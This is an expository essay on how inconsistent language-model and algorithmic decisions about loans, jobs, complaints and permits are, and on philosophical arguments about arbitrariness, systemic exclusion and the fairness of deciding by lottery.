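GPT-4o-mini gave different decisions about money on two versions of the same complaint 3.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3 per cent of the time. Jev did so 2.6 to 3.3 per cent of the time, depending on which GPT model's award rate its threshold was set to match. Rewording does not account for all of these differences, because when Priest later sent identical texts to GPT-4o-mini again, the remedy changed for 2.8 per cent of them.

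These rates look low partly because the models rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6 per cent of the versions. If it had done so at random, its decisions on two versions would have differed only 2 × 0.086 × 0.914 = 15.7 per cent of the time. In half of the actual disagreements, or 1.9 per cent of all pairs, the first version got money and the second did not. Dividing 1.9 by 8.6 gives a 22 per cent chance that a complaint awarded money in one wording would get none in another. For GPT-5-mini, which awarded money to 11.4 per cent of the versions, the same calculation gives 28 per cent.

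An audit that only compared groups would have missed this, because rewording helps some complainants and hurts others, and these changes mostly cancel in a group average. Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status people did slightly better, but no group's rate of monetary awards differed from its counterpart's by more than 0.5 percentage points.

Priest also checked that the systems responded to the facts. For 200 complaints, one edit added a documented bank error with a financial loss, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary awards differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two versions. Across the three systems, these edits affected the remedy 49 to 387 times as much as the biggest gap between groups. This result is reassuring about bias but much less so about instability, because individual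 changes in opposite directions cancel out in the gap between groups.

Factual changes introduced by the rewriting models seem to explain little of GPT-4o-mini's disagreement. Two other models compared a sample of the rewritten versions with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 3.3 per cent contained a change that could affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 judged that 11.7 per cent did. Excluding every flagged version reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on the audited complaints only from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent.

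Priest then tried rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps for education and socioeconomic status by 94 and 87 per cent, but it reversed Jev's gaps for age and education. It did not clearly stabilise individual decisions for either model. With the remedies numbered 0 to 2, the average difference in remedy between two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance. Priest's explanation is that a standardised text is itself another paraphrase, and the decision remains sensitive to its exact wording.

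### How much the rules leave open

Other rewording experiments found both much higher and lower rates. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the length, layout or polish of fictional résumés without changing the qualifications. This altered the result in 28.5 to 45.6 per cent of comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model. However, the models were small and old, and a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates at the same level of competence, where a slight change in either score is enough to alter the result.

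In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested eight models on loans, emergency triage and appeals against grades, where explicit rules settled every case. In one scenario, the bank requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672. They added either an emotional story or a neutral passage of the same length. The decision differed in 2.9 per cent of 6,734 matched pairs, and nearly as many changes favoured the applicant as went against them. The temperature was 0.7, so sampling alone could explain these changes.

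Joan's bank could make her case equally clear by requiring six months in the current job. The model would then have little reason to approve her, however she described her savings. The bank's rules now leave open how much four months in a job should count, so her wording can affect the result more.

### A different procedure selects different people

Switching between Gao and Jiang's two procedures changed many more decisions than rerunning either one. In a single run with GPT-5.5, switching from one call to two agents added 42 of the 200 borderline applications and removed six of the 200 strong ones. Lowering the cut-off for the one-call procedure could also have added applications, but it could not have removed any.

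The procedures selected different people even when they advanced similar numbers of applications. Gao and Jiang measured the overlap between two runs as the number of applications that both advanced, divided by the number that at least one advanced. With GPT-5.5, two runs of the same procedure overlapped by 66 to 87 per cent, while runs of different procedures overlapped by only 35 to 43 per cent. Many applications that advanced every time under one procedure did not under the other, so an applicant who advances consistently with one employer can be rejected by another that uses the same model with a different procedure.

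Some of the disagreement in any single comparison, though, arises because the same procedure can give a different decision when rerun. In the first run, the procedures disagreed about 21 strong applications across the two models. When Gao and Jiang reran these, the procedures gave opposite decisions every time for only six. In 13 of the other 15, the two-agent decision changed between runs. An employer who wants to know what a new procedure changes therefore has to run both the old and new procedures several times.

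### Changes concentrate in close cases

Researchers have collected more repeated runs on models that grade other models' answers than on models that make decisions about people. The grader only picks the better of two texts or decides whether an answer meets a criterion, but the tests are large enough to show which cases get different decisions from one run to the next.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature zero on 5,000 comparisons between answers. On average, two runs disagreed on 4.94 per cent of the comparisons. All ten runs gave the same verdict on 87.5 per cent of them. On the remaining 12.5 per cent, two runs disagreed 39.6 per cent of the time on average. These disagreements hardly affected the totals, and the top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs.

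An overall score can stay stable while many individual verdicts change. In Yorke (2026), *Behind Aggregate Scores*, GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts three times. The overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100, but on average 21.2 per cent of outcomes changed between win, tie and loss. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Yorke used a separate run to measure how clear each verdict was, so that the same random variation could not affect both the measure of clarity and the measure of change. The outcome changed for 43.4 per cent of prompts tied in that run and about 5 per cent of those with the clearest verdicts.

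Jev shows the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when Jev graded the same answers five times, 2.9 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once. Every change was on an item whose average probability of meeting the criterion was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Staff who look only at totals can miss how often two runs decide the same case differently. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, used to select papers for a literature review, kept 493 of 1,131 records in one run and 509 in the next. The two runs disagreed about 94 records.

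Graders differ widely in how often they give different verdicts on the same comparison. In Ayyagari's tests, the disagreement rate ranged from 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.71 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another set of prompts. Among comparisons where the verdict changed at all, the rate was between 34 and 40 per cent for every grader. The more stable graders had fewer close cases, but those cases were about as close as the other graders' close cases.

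The complaints study found a similar pattern in decisions about people. For 85.4 per cent of complaints, GPT-4o-mini made the same decision about money on all 36 versions. The average disagreement of 3.8 per cent therefore comes entirely from the other 14.6 per cent, where two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about 26 per cent of the time.

### What a 5 per cent disagreement rate can hide

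Suppose a bank reruns its system on past applications and finds a disagreement rate of 5 per cent. This could mean that every applicant faces a small risk. Solving 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.05 gives a favourable probability of 0.974 or 0.026, so each applicant would get their less likely outcome about once in 39 runs. But it could also mean that a tenth of the applicants have a favourable probability of 0.5 and everyone else has 0 or 1:

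0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05.

With 10,000 applicants, the second possibility means that a coin toss effectively decides 1,000 cases, while the other 9,000 applicants would get the same decision every time. Joan, whose disagreement rate is 0.42, could easily be a customer of this bank, even though two runs of its system agree 95 per cent of the time.

The bank can't distinguish the two possibilities by running every file twice, because both predict disagreement on 5 per cent of files. A third run doesn't help either. The chance that three runs are not unanimous is always 3*p*(1 − *p*), or one and a half times the disagreement rate, however the risk is distributed. Only with four or more runs do the predictions separate:

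| Runs per file | Files with any change, if everyone faces a small risk | Files with any change, if a tenth are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 22.9% | 10.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a disagreement rate of almost exactly 5 per cent, and Ayyagari found that 12.5 per cent of its comparisons changed over ten runs, which is much closer to the second possibility.

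### Systems in actual use

None of these researchers reran a system that an employer, lender or public office was using to decide about its own applicants. The credit researchers used real applications but ran them through small models in their own set-up. Priest used real complaints, but the rewritten versions and the remedies were experimental. The number of real applicants who are close cases for the systems that decide about them is therefore unknown. It is also hard to guess, because it depends so much on where each system's cut-off lies.

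There is even less evidence on residence permits. Chun and Elkins added five immigration scenarios to their experiment and again found that emotional stories had very little effect. They left out rules that rely heavily on waivers or rebuttable presumptions, because a personal story could legitimately matter there. One would expect a model's decisions to vary most under those rules.

Evidence on recent models is also thin. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than either model in the résumé study. The model was given the same prompt five times on the same day, asking whether a study of a blood glucose meter met a testing requirement. It answered yes once, no once, and three times that it could not determine the answer.

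## What makes a decision arbitrary, and whether that wrongs the person

If Joan found out that the first bank's system would have approved her in 70 per cent of runs, she would probably call her refusal arbitrary. She might say the same about the second bank if she learned how many of its possible models would have accepted her. But "arbitrary" has several meanings, and whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone is a separate question. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that it usually doesn't, as long as only one employer or lender makes it.

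### What people mean by "arbitrary"

Creel, a philosopher, and Hellman, a legal scholar, start with three possible meanings of "arbitrary": unpredictable, not governed by a rule, and unreasonable.

Joan could not have predicted either refusal, and this kind of uncertainty makes it harder to plan. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, point out that job applicants whose results vary from model to model can't tell which applications deserve the most effort. If they try to improve their chances, the next model update may undo the benefit. Creel and Hellman accept that people have an interest in being able to plan, but doubt that this gives them a right to a predictable lender. Someone who applies for a job because of the advertised criteria may have a complaint if the employer ignores those criteria, but only because the employer invited people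 to rely on them. Even that is uncertain, because an employer might interview three candidates who meet the criteria, realise that the job needs different skills, and hire someone else, apparently without wronging the three.

Creel and Hellman quickly dismiss the idea that algorithms follow no rule, since an algorithm, they say, is a set of rules and gives the same result for the same input. The second bank's scoring model does this, but the first bank's language model can refuse Joan on one run and approve her on the next. They add that an algorithm with a random element is still reproducible "at a higher level of abstraction". In Joan's case, the bank could reproduce her 70 per cent chance but not her answer. But almost any procedure would count as following a rule by this standard, including tossing a coin for every loan applicant.

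The principle of treating like cases alike faces the same difficulty. The first bank may approve one of two people with identical files and refuse the other, but Creel and Hellman would describe its whole procedure, including the random element, as a single rule applied consistently. The second bank always treats identical files identically, but it may accept only one of two people who are equally likely to repay. Creel and Hellman reply that people are alike only with respect to some purpose, here repaying loans, so the complaint amounts to saying that the model could predict repayment more accurately.

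That leaves the idea that an arbitrary decision is an unreasonable one. A lender might refuse a loan for the sake of the public, the applicant or its own profits. If it had a duty to act for the public or the applicant and didn't, that failure would be the wrong, and calling it arbitrary would add nothing. Creel and Hellman therefore settle on a less demanding standard, under which a lender acts arbitrarily if its method serves the lender's own aims badly. A single mistake doesn't show this, because every method makes some. Showing it requires good evidence that another method would do better overall.

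By this standard, the second bank did not act arbitrarily, because its model is as accurate as any it could have had, even though it had no reason to choose that one over the others. The first bank probably did act arbitrarily. Suppose that 70 per cent of the applicants who share Joan's 70 per cent chance of a favourable output would repay, and that the draw is unrelated to which of them would. Approving all of them would be right 70 per cent of the time. Deciding each case by a single run would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time. The bank could serve its own interests better by running each file several times and following the majority, and the extra runs would presumably cost little compared with an £8,000 loan.

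### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. People choose when they decide for reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent between the alternatives. In one of Ullmann-Margalit's examples, someone offers you a bowl of identical sweets. You have a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take any particular one, and it would be silly to go without because of that. Picking can be rational even when there are reasons to prefer one option, if finding them isn't worth the effort, as when booking a hotel. It can also be rational when a lot depends on which of two doors you open and you know nothing about either.

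A developer with several equally accurate models is in much the same position as the shopper, with a reason to use one of them but no reason to use any particular one. Unlike the soup cans, however, the applicants have something to lose. Joan loses a loan if the developer picks a model that rejects her.

Many developers never choose between models because they never see the alternatives. They train a model with the default seed, check its accuracy and deploy it. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call unconsidered choices like this "arbitrary", including those that people make without knowing there was a choice. They call a selection random if someone deliberately left it to chance. In their terms, the second bank's choice of model is arbitrary if nobody thought about it, although by Creel and Hellman's standard it is not. The first bank's draw would be random if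 someone there decided to let chance settle close cases, and arbitrary if the bank merely left the temperature at its default.

### The demand for a justification

Black and colleagues think that the existence of equally accurate models leads to a "crisis in justifiability". A lender could once defend its model as the most accurate one, on the assumption that there was only one such model. Without that assumption, someone in Joan's position can argue as follows:

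1. A lender that refuses someone must be able to justify the decision to that person.
2. An equally accurate procedure would have accepted her.
3. Nothing justifies using the actual procedure instead of that one.
4. Therefore, the refusal is unjustified.

Whether lenders owe applicants a justification is debatable. Black and colleagues point to two US laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which require lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons. They think these laws assume that lenders should have good reasons for how they make decisions. But they acknowledge that lenders only have to explain a decision, and need not justify their method unless it disproportionately harms a protected group. Creel and Hellman think explanations have other purposes. Explanations can deter lenders from using forbidden factors such as race, show applicants what to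 improve, and let them correct errors, such as a record of a bankruptcy that never happened. An explanation can do all of this even if the lender's method is poor.

The claim that an equally accurate procedure would have accepted Joan proves little by itself because, as Black and colleagues note, such a model always exists in theory. If the second bank added an exception for Joan to its existing model, accuracy on 10,000 applicants would change by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. But the bank could do the same for someone who was certain to default, so everyone it refused would have the same complaint. The argument is persuasive only if a competent developer could easily have produced the favourable model in the ordinary course of work. This is probably true for Joan, whose favourable probability is 0.7. Someone with a probability of 0.02 would have a much weaker complaint.

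The hardest claim to assess is that nothing justifies using one procedure instead of the other. Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of them qualified. One model finds nine of the ten but misses Juan, and another finds nine but misses Alice. Both are right about 99.9 per cent of the applicants. If the employer switches to the model that accepts Juan, Alice can make the same complaint. Black and colleagues report the legal scholar Pauline Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to one model over an equally accurate alternative, and reply that accuracy doesn't require any particular result for a given person either. Joan therefore can't insist on the model that favours her, but she can reasonably ask how the bank decided which one to use.

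Black and colleagues propose a way to answer her. The developer should first write down and defend what any acceptable model must do, which might include being over 95 per cent accurate, using only recent banking activity, and having nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. The developer should also record how far time and money limited the search. Several models will usually qualify, so the developer must then choose and defend a way to settle their disagreements. Black and colleagues recommend that governments follow the majority of the models, because governments have a special duty to be consistent. They consider drawing a model afresh for each person suitable for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show. They suggest that lenders and employers might each draw one model at random and use it for everyone, so that they don't all rely on the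 same one.

Suppose one developer never thought about the seed, another followed this whole process and then drew a seed at random, and both ended up with the same model. Joan is refused either way, but the careful developer can tell her that the bank considered the alternatives, and that an equally accurate model that was right about her would have been wrong about someone else. This justifies the procedure without showing why Joan should be the one wrongly refused. As the example of Juan and Alice shows, no lender could show that, and it seems too much to demand. Justifying the procedure therefore seems to be enough when the models really are equally good. It would not excuse the first bank for running each file only once, because a better procedure is easily available.

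### Why one arbitrary refusal may wrong nobody

Creel and Hellman reject the first step of the argument. If Joan complains that the bank's method is bad at making money for the bank, she is in effect claiming that the bank owes it to her to pursue its own profits efficiently. They see no basis for such a duty. The bank should take her interests into account, but that doesn't oblige it to serve its own interests well. A manager who only interviews people with purple shoelaces will miss good candidates but doesn't wrong them, whereas rejecting people because of their race wrongs them even if doing so is profitable. Banning irrational decisions may help to expose racist ones, but in their view that doesn't make irrationality wrong in itself.

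Joan could instead object that the bank let a random draw decide an £8,000 loan to save the price of a few more runs, even if she doesn't care about its profits. Creel and Hellman agree that the bank must consider her interests, and it seems to have given those interests too little weight. Their argument does not rule out this complaint of carelessness.

They do think the situation changes when many institutions make the same arbitrary decision. Suppose a model's training data includes only a few graduates of Williams College, an American college, and they all happened to default, so the model learns to reject Williams graduates. These graduates can go elsewhere if only one lender uses the model, but they can't get a loan at all if every lender uses it. This is systemic exclusion, in which many institutions reject the same person because their decisions are correlated. It can happen even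 when the institutions use different models, if the developers trained them on the same data.

Being shut out of work or credit limits what people can do with their lives. Creel and Hellman expect this to be objectionable on many moral theories, though they do not defend any one of them. They argue that a harm this serious needs a justification, and that an arbitrary tool provides none. An accurate tool serves the companies' aims, but even that may not justify the exclusion. The wrong therefore lies in the exclusion, and arbitrariness matters only because it removes a possible justification. Creel and Hellman would like governments to break up dominant vendors, and developers to build some randomness into their models.

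It is less clear who has wronged the excluded person. Each lender could say that its decision would have been acceptable if it had acted alone, and may not know which models the others use.

Disagreement between models can also help people by making systemic exclusion less likely. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between three credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale saw this as a sign that many of the scores were arbitrary. But the disagreement also means that someone with a bad score from one bureau may have a better one from another.

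### How to measure systemic exclusion

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, define the systemic exclusion rate as the share of people whom every institution rejects. For *n* people and *m* institutions, it is

exclusion rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Πⱼ **1**[*o*ᵢⱼ = 0],

where *o*ᵢⱼ is 1 if institution *j* accepts person *i* and 0 if it does not. The product is 1 only for someone with no acceptances.

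Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, all ten reject the same 75 per cent. If instead every applicant has an independent 25 per cent chance with each employer, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent.

Ten employers making their own draws from one language model would not usually get anywhere near 5.6 per cent, because applicants' chances differ. Suppose the model always accepts 20 per cent of applicants, always rejects 70 per cent, and gives the other 10 per cent an even chance. It still accepts a quarter overall, but fresh draws only help the close cases:

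| Employers | Everyone has an independent 25% chance | Fresh draws, but only 10% are close cases | One shared model with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

For a close case like Joan, though, the difference is large. If ten banks each ran the first bank's system on her file, the chance that all ten would refuse her is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all used the second bank's model, all ten would refuse her. The randomness that makes the first bank's refusal hard to defend also makes her very unlikely to go without a loan.

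Deliberate randomness can have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues simulated employers that each had room for a quarter of the applicants. Each employer gave half its places to the strongest applicants and filled the rest by lottery from the next strongest. In one version, this lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2 per cent, but reduced the exclusion rate by more than 20 per cent when there were more than two employers.

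### How often everyone rejects the same person

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, but the same model rarely scored an applicant at two different employers. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, however, so different models often scored the same game results.

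Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent failed the screening for all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the overall average rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have failed all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent failed all ten, compared with about 0.02 per cent on the same assumption. Only 522 people applied to ten, so the 4 per cent is about 21 people.

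Bommasani and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The exclusion rate in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from having a single vendor. But the fictional applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while the real ones at pymetrics presumably differed in how well they suited the jobs. Even employers that shared no vendor would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of the applicants' quality, it's impossible to know how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

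When the vendor pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants had to apply for 25 related positions to bring the share rejected from every one below 0.1 per cent, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

Using models from different vendors may help less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models scored 60 real résumés, and simulated firms each interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the decisions were independent. Again, some of these applicants may have been unsuitable. But the models also tended to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one set of tests, when two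 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. All of these models are now old.

Kim and colleagues also found some advantages to a shared model. They simulated a job market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one job to fill. Half the applicants would go without a job whatever the firms did, because a firm whose first choice turned it down would make an offer to someone else. With a shared model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, since the favourites had several offers to choose from. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made them about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely if firms ranked applicants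 at random. But the most suitable applicants were less likely to get a job at all. A high exclusion rate at the interview stage therefore does not necessarily mean that fewer people find work, though the same people may still miss out each time.

### Courts, promises and public offices

Creel and Hellman exclude criminal justice from their argument because the stakes for defendants are so high that courts have a duty to be accurate. Jain and colleagues, who favour randomness in many other areas, exclude it too. A court has to establish whether the accusation against a defendant is true, not compare defendants and share out a scarce good among them. A prisoner whose risk rating depends on the choice of model can therefore complain even if no other institution uses that model.

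Promises are another exception. If Joan's bank advertises that it decides every application on its merits, she could argue that deciding hers by a random draw breaks that promise. It would be harder to argue that the bank had promised her an approval, because its rules don't specify how much four months in a job should count.

Creel and Hellman also limit their argument to decisions that have no specific criteria, and they defend it with examples of private employers and lenders. The argument does not easily apply to an immigration office. They argue that people don't owe it to others to pursue their own aims efficiently, but the office applies criteria set by law rather than pursuing its own aims. Someone who meets those criteria may be entitled to a residence permit. If the office refuses an entitled applicant because of an unlucky sample from a model, it withholds something it owes them.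 Creel and Hellman could say that the wrong is the breach of duty and not the arbitrariness, but this would make little difference to the applicant. Where the law gives officials some discretion, applicants may have no such entitlement, but they can still appeal to the government's duty to be consistent and to legal rules against arbitrary decisions.

An immigration office is also the only institution in the country that can grant the permit, so a single refusal excludes the applicant completely, and the exclusion rate equals the refusal rate. Creel and Hellman's reason for tolerating an isolated arbitrary decision is therefore much weaker here.

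Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point that people must pass through to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is a strict requirement rather than a preference. They argue that a severe bottleneck needs attention even if there is a legitimate reason for it. A residence permit fits this description well, since someone without one may be unable to work or rent a home in the country.

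However, they do not think a single decision-maker is always bad. They imagine a wealthy society in which one algorithm gives 99 per cent of people a good life, and a different 1 per cent miss out each year. People there still have many chances. By the same reasoning, an office that samples a new output for each application and lets people reapply cheaply would do less harm than one that refuses the same people every time. But the chance to reapply does not help someone who has to leave the country after the first refusal.

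## When deciding by lot is fair

Jain and colleagues want employers to fill some of their places by lottery. People have long settled competing claims by lot, though sometimes this has met with protest. The English council of Brighton and Hove caused a public outcry when it decided to allocate school places this way. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends lotteries for school places and suggests that they make people uneasy because everyone really wants the same education for every child.

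Philosophers who think lotteries can be fair disagree about why. John Broome thinks a lottery treats people's claims equally, to some extent, when not all of those claims can be met. Peter Stone thinks a lottery is valuable because it keeps bad reasons out of the decision. Others doubt that anyone ever has a duty to hold one.

### Broome's argument from claims

In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome asked when fairness requires random selection. He developed his answer in a 1990 article, *Fairness*. Piller reconstructs the argument and quotes its main steps in *Treating Broome Fairly*.

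There can be many reasons to give someone a good. A hospital might have reason to treat a scientist because the scientist's research could later help thousands of people, but it doesn't owe the scientist treatment on those grounds. Broome calls a reason a "claim" only when it is a duty owed to the person who would receive the good. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, but not every need creates one. In Piller's example, someone needs an onion for dinner. A neighbour they have helped in the past may owe them one, but hardly anyone else does.

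In Broome's theory, claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement is one of fairness, which for Broome is purely comparative, so whether a person has been treated fairly depends on how others with claims fared. If everyone with an equal claim gets the same amount, the distribution is perfectly fair, even if that amount is nothing.

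Suppose a theatre has one seat left for a sold-out opening night, and two volunteers, Nora and Felix, each spent 50 hours painting the set. Their claims to the seat are equal, and half a seat is no use to anyone. The theatre has three options:

| What the theatre does | Equal chances? | Equal outcomes? | Does anyone use the seat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the seat empty | Yes, none for either | Yes | No |
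| Tosses a coin | Yes, one half each | No | Yes |
| Gives the seat to Nora | No | No | Yes |

Leaving the seat empty is fairest, and tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving the seat to Nora. But an empty seat benefits nobody, so Broome recommends a lottery when the benefit of using the good outweighs the fairness lost by not withholding it, which is usually, but not always, the case. Piller describes children who would rather give up a Sunday outing than see a brother or sister win the draw that decides where the family goes. Broome's theory lends their preference some support, because giving up the outing would be fairer than holding the draw.

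Broome writes that the lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". It does not make up for missing information. An expert who knew everything about Nora and Felix would still find their claims equal and, if they understood fairness, would also toss the coin.

Now suppose that Nora worked 51 hours and Felix 49. Broome thinks that a weaker claim still requires some satisfaction, and that it would be implausible for a tiny difference to reduce Felix's chance from one half to zero. If lotteries were appropriate only for exactly equal claims, the slightest difference in strength would matter more than the fairness a lottery brings, and fairness is too important for that. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get higher chances. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, states the rule concisely: each person's relative chance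 should equal the relative strength of their claim. If person *i* has a claim of strength *c*ᵢ, then

chance of person *i* = *c*ᵢ / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over everyone with a claim. The theatre could put 100 tickets in a hat, 51 with Nora's name and 49 with Felix's.

### What a chance is worth to the loser

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager defend lotteries in a similar way to Broome. They argue that a lottery divides an indivisible good by dividing it into probabilities. If there are *G* units of the good and *P* people with equal claims, each person gets a *G*/*P* chance of one unit. On this view, Nora and Felix would each get half a seat. But after the draw, one of them has a whole seat and the other has nothing.

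As the title of his article *Let Them Eat Chances* (1996) suggests, Wasserman is skeptical that having a chance at a good makes up for not getting it. Stone builds on Wasserman's work in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). He argues that if chances did make up for it, losers should get larger chances than winners. That is impossible because nobody is a loser until the draw is over, and by then the chances are gone.

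Henning develops the objection further in *From Choice to Chance?* with an example of several hungry people and one can of food. If the organisers first hand out can openers and then decide who gets the can, everyone will want an opener. But it would be a mean joke to tell those who end up without the can that at least they have an opener. Henning suspects that people likewise want chances only because of what they may lead to.

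In another of Henning's examples, a rescuer can save only one of two people. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is on a piece of paper, written earlier. If you are one of the two and don't know whose name it is, your prospects are equally good either way. Suppose you then come to think there is a 51 per cent chance that the name is yours. You should now hope the rescuer uses the paper. But if a chance in a fair lottery were a good in itself, it might make up for the lost percentage point, and you could rationally prefer the coin despite the lower probability of survival. Henning thinks this shows that the value of the chance has been counted twice.

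Saunders believes that the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone prefers some chance to none. Henning accepts the preference but explains it more simply: beforehand, a chance affects how much a person can expect to gain, but it is worth nothing to someone who already knows they have lost.

Piller replies that Henning and Stone have misread Broome. On Piller's reading, the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, not Felix's claim to the seat. Broome does not need chances to be goods, only that giving people equal chances is one relevant way of treating them equally. This makes Broome's theory consistent, but if a chance is worth nothing to Felix in itself, it is not obvious why having the same chance as Nora should matter any more than having the same can opener. The best answer is probably that the theatre controls how likely each of them is to get the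 seat, and that controlling this is already a way of treating them well or badly.

Spiekermann offers another answer. He argues that people who lose out in a random decision should get a reason to accept it, and that equal chances beforehand are not enough. It must also be true that the loser could easily have won. On this view, the chance lets the theatre truthfully tell Felix that he could easily have been chosen, even if it doesn't compensate him for anything. The theatre could not tell him this if it had simply preferred Nora.

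### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone's own defence of lotteries is that they keep bad reasons out of a decision, and it does not depend on chances being worth anything. The theatre manager may like Nora better, or may want a favour from her family. A coin toss selects without reasons, so neither motive can affect the choice. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect, and argues in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* that every argument for or against deciding by lot ultimately appeals to it, including those that seem to be about fairness or incentives.

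A lottery excludes good reasons as well as bad ones, so Stone recommends it only when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good. Equal claims are the clearest case. Once the theatre has counted the hours and found them equal, it has no good reason to prefer either volunteer, so any reason that influenced the choice would be a bad one.

A lottery can sanitize a decision only until people know the outcome, as Stone notes in a passage quoted in a review of *The Luck of the Draw*. Nobody can bribe a juror before the draw, because nobody knows who the jurors will be, but afterwards the jurors are as open to bribery as anyone else. The reviewer thinks this makes choosing legislators by lot a weak defence against corruption, since they serve much longer than jurors.

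Saunders compares lotteries with two other ways of allocating a school place. A school could use an ability test, but if ability strengthens a child's claim, the test only measures the claims and cannot break a tie between equal ones. It could auction the place, but where wealth is unjustly unequal, this would favour children with richer parents.

Many schools give priority to children who live nearby. Saunders thinks this could be fair if it were a "natural lottery", meaning a chance event that people agree to use instead of drawing lots. For example, if something valuable fell from the sky and neither of two neighbours could predict where it would land, they might reasonably agree that whoever was closest should keep it. But where a child lives isn't a matter of chance in this way. Houses near good schools cost more, so the rule predictably favours richer families.

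Saunders uses a more extreme example to explain whose point of view matters. A white child and a black child have equal claims to one place at a school, and the school always admits the white child. Someone who had an equal chance of being either child would have a 50 per cent chance of admission, the same as with a coin toss. But no real child is in that position, and the black child, who already knows the result, could reasonably reject the rule. He concludes that the chances must be equal for the actual people involved, not just for someone who doesn't know who they will be.

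Henning accepts that it matters to keep bad reasons out of the decision, but argues that this takes much less than a fair lottery. He adapts an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which a rescuer rolls a 365-sided die to choose a date, then saves the person whose birthday comes next. If one person's birthday falls a week before the other's, that person wins on about 358 of the 365 possible rolls. The chances are extremely unequal, but prejudice can't affect the choice because the rescuer doesn't know either birthday. A rescuer without prejudice could also keep bad reasons out by simply picking someone.

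Stone might answer that hardly anyone can be trusted to pick without prejudice. Henning replies that hardly anyone could then be trusted to judge whether two claims are equal, which has to happen before the draw. A sexist manager will probably undervalue a woman's claim from the start, and so never hold a lottery between her and a man whose claim is equal. Trusting people so little would also be a reason to hold lotteries when claims seem clearly unequal, which few people would accept.

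This is a good objection to the idea that avoiding prejudice requires equal chances. A reviewer of *The Luck of the Draw* makes a similar point by citing the philosopher Matt Cavanagh, who argued that one can prevent partiality without giving people equal chances. Lotteries can still be useful, though. A manager who picks Nora without prejudice will have trouble convincing Felix of it, whereas Felix can watch a coin toss. Henning does not object to using lotteries for practical reasons. He denies only that anyone has shown them to be a moral duty.

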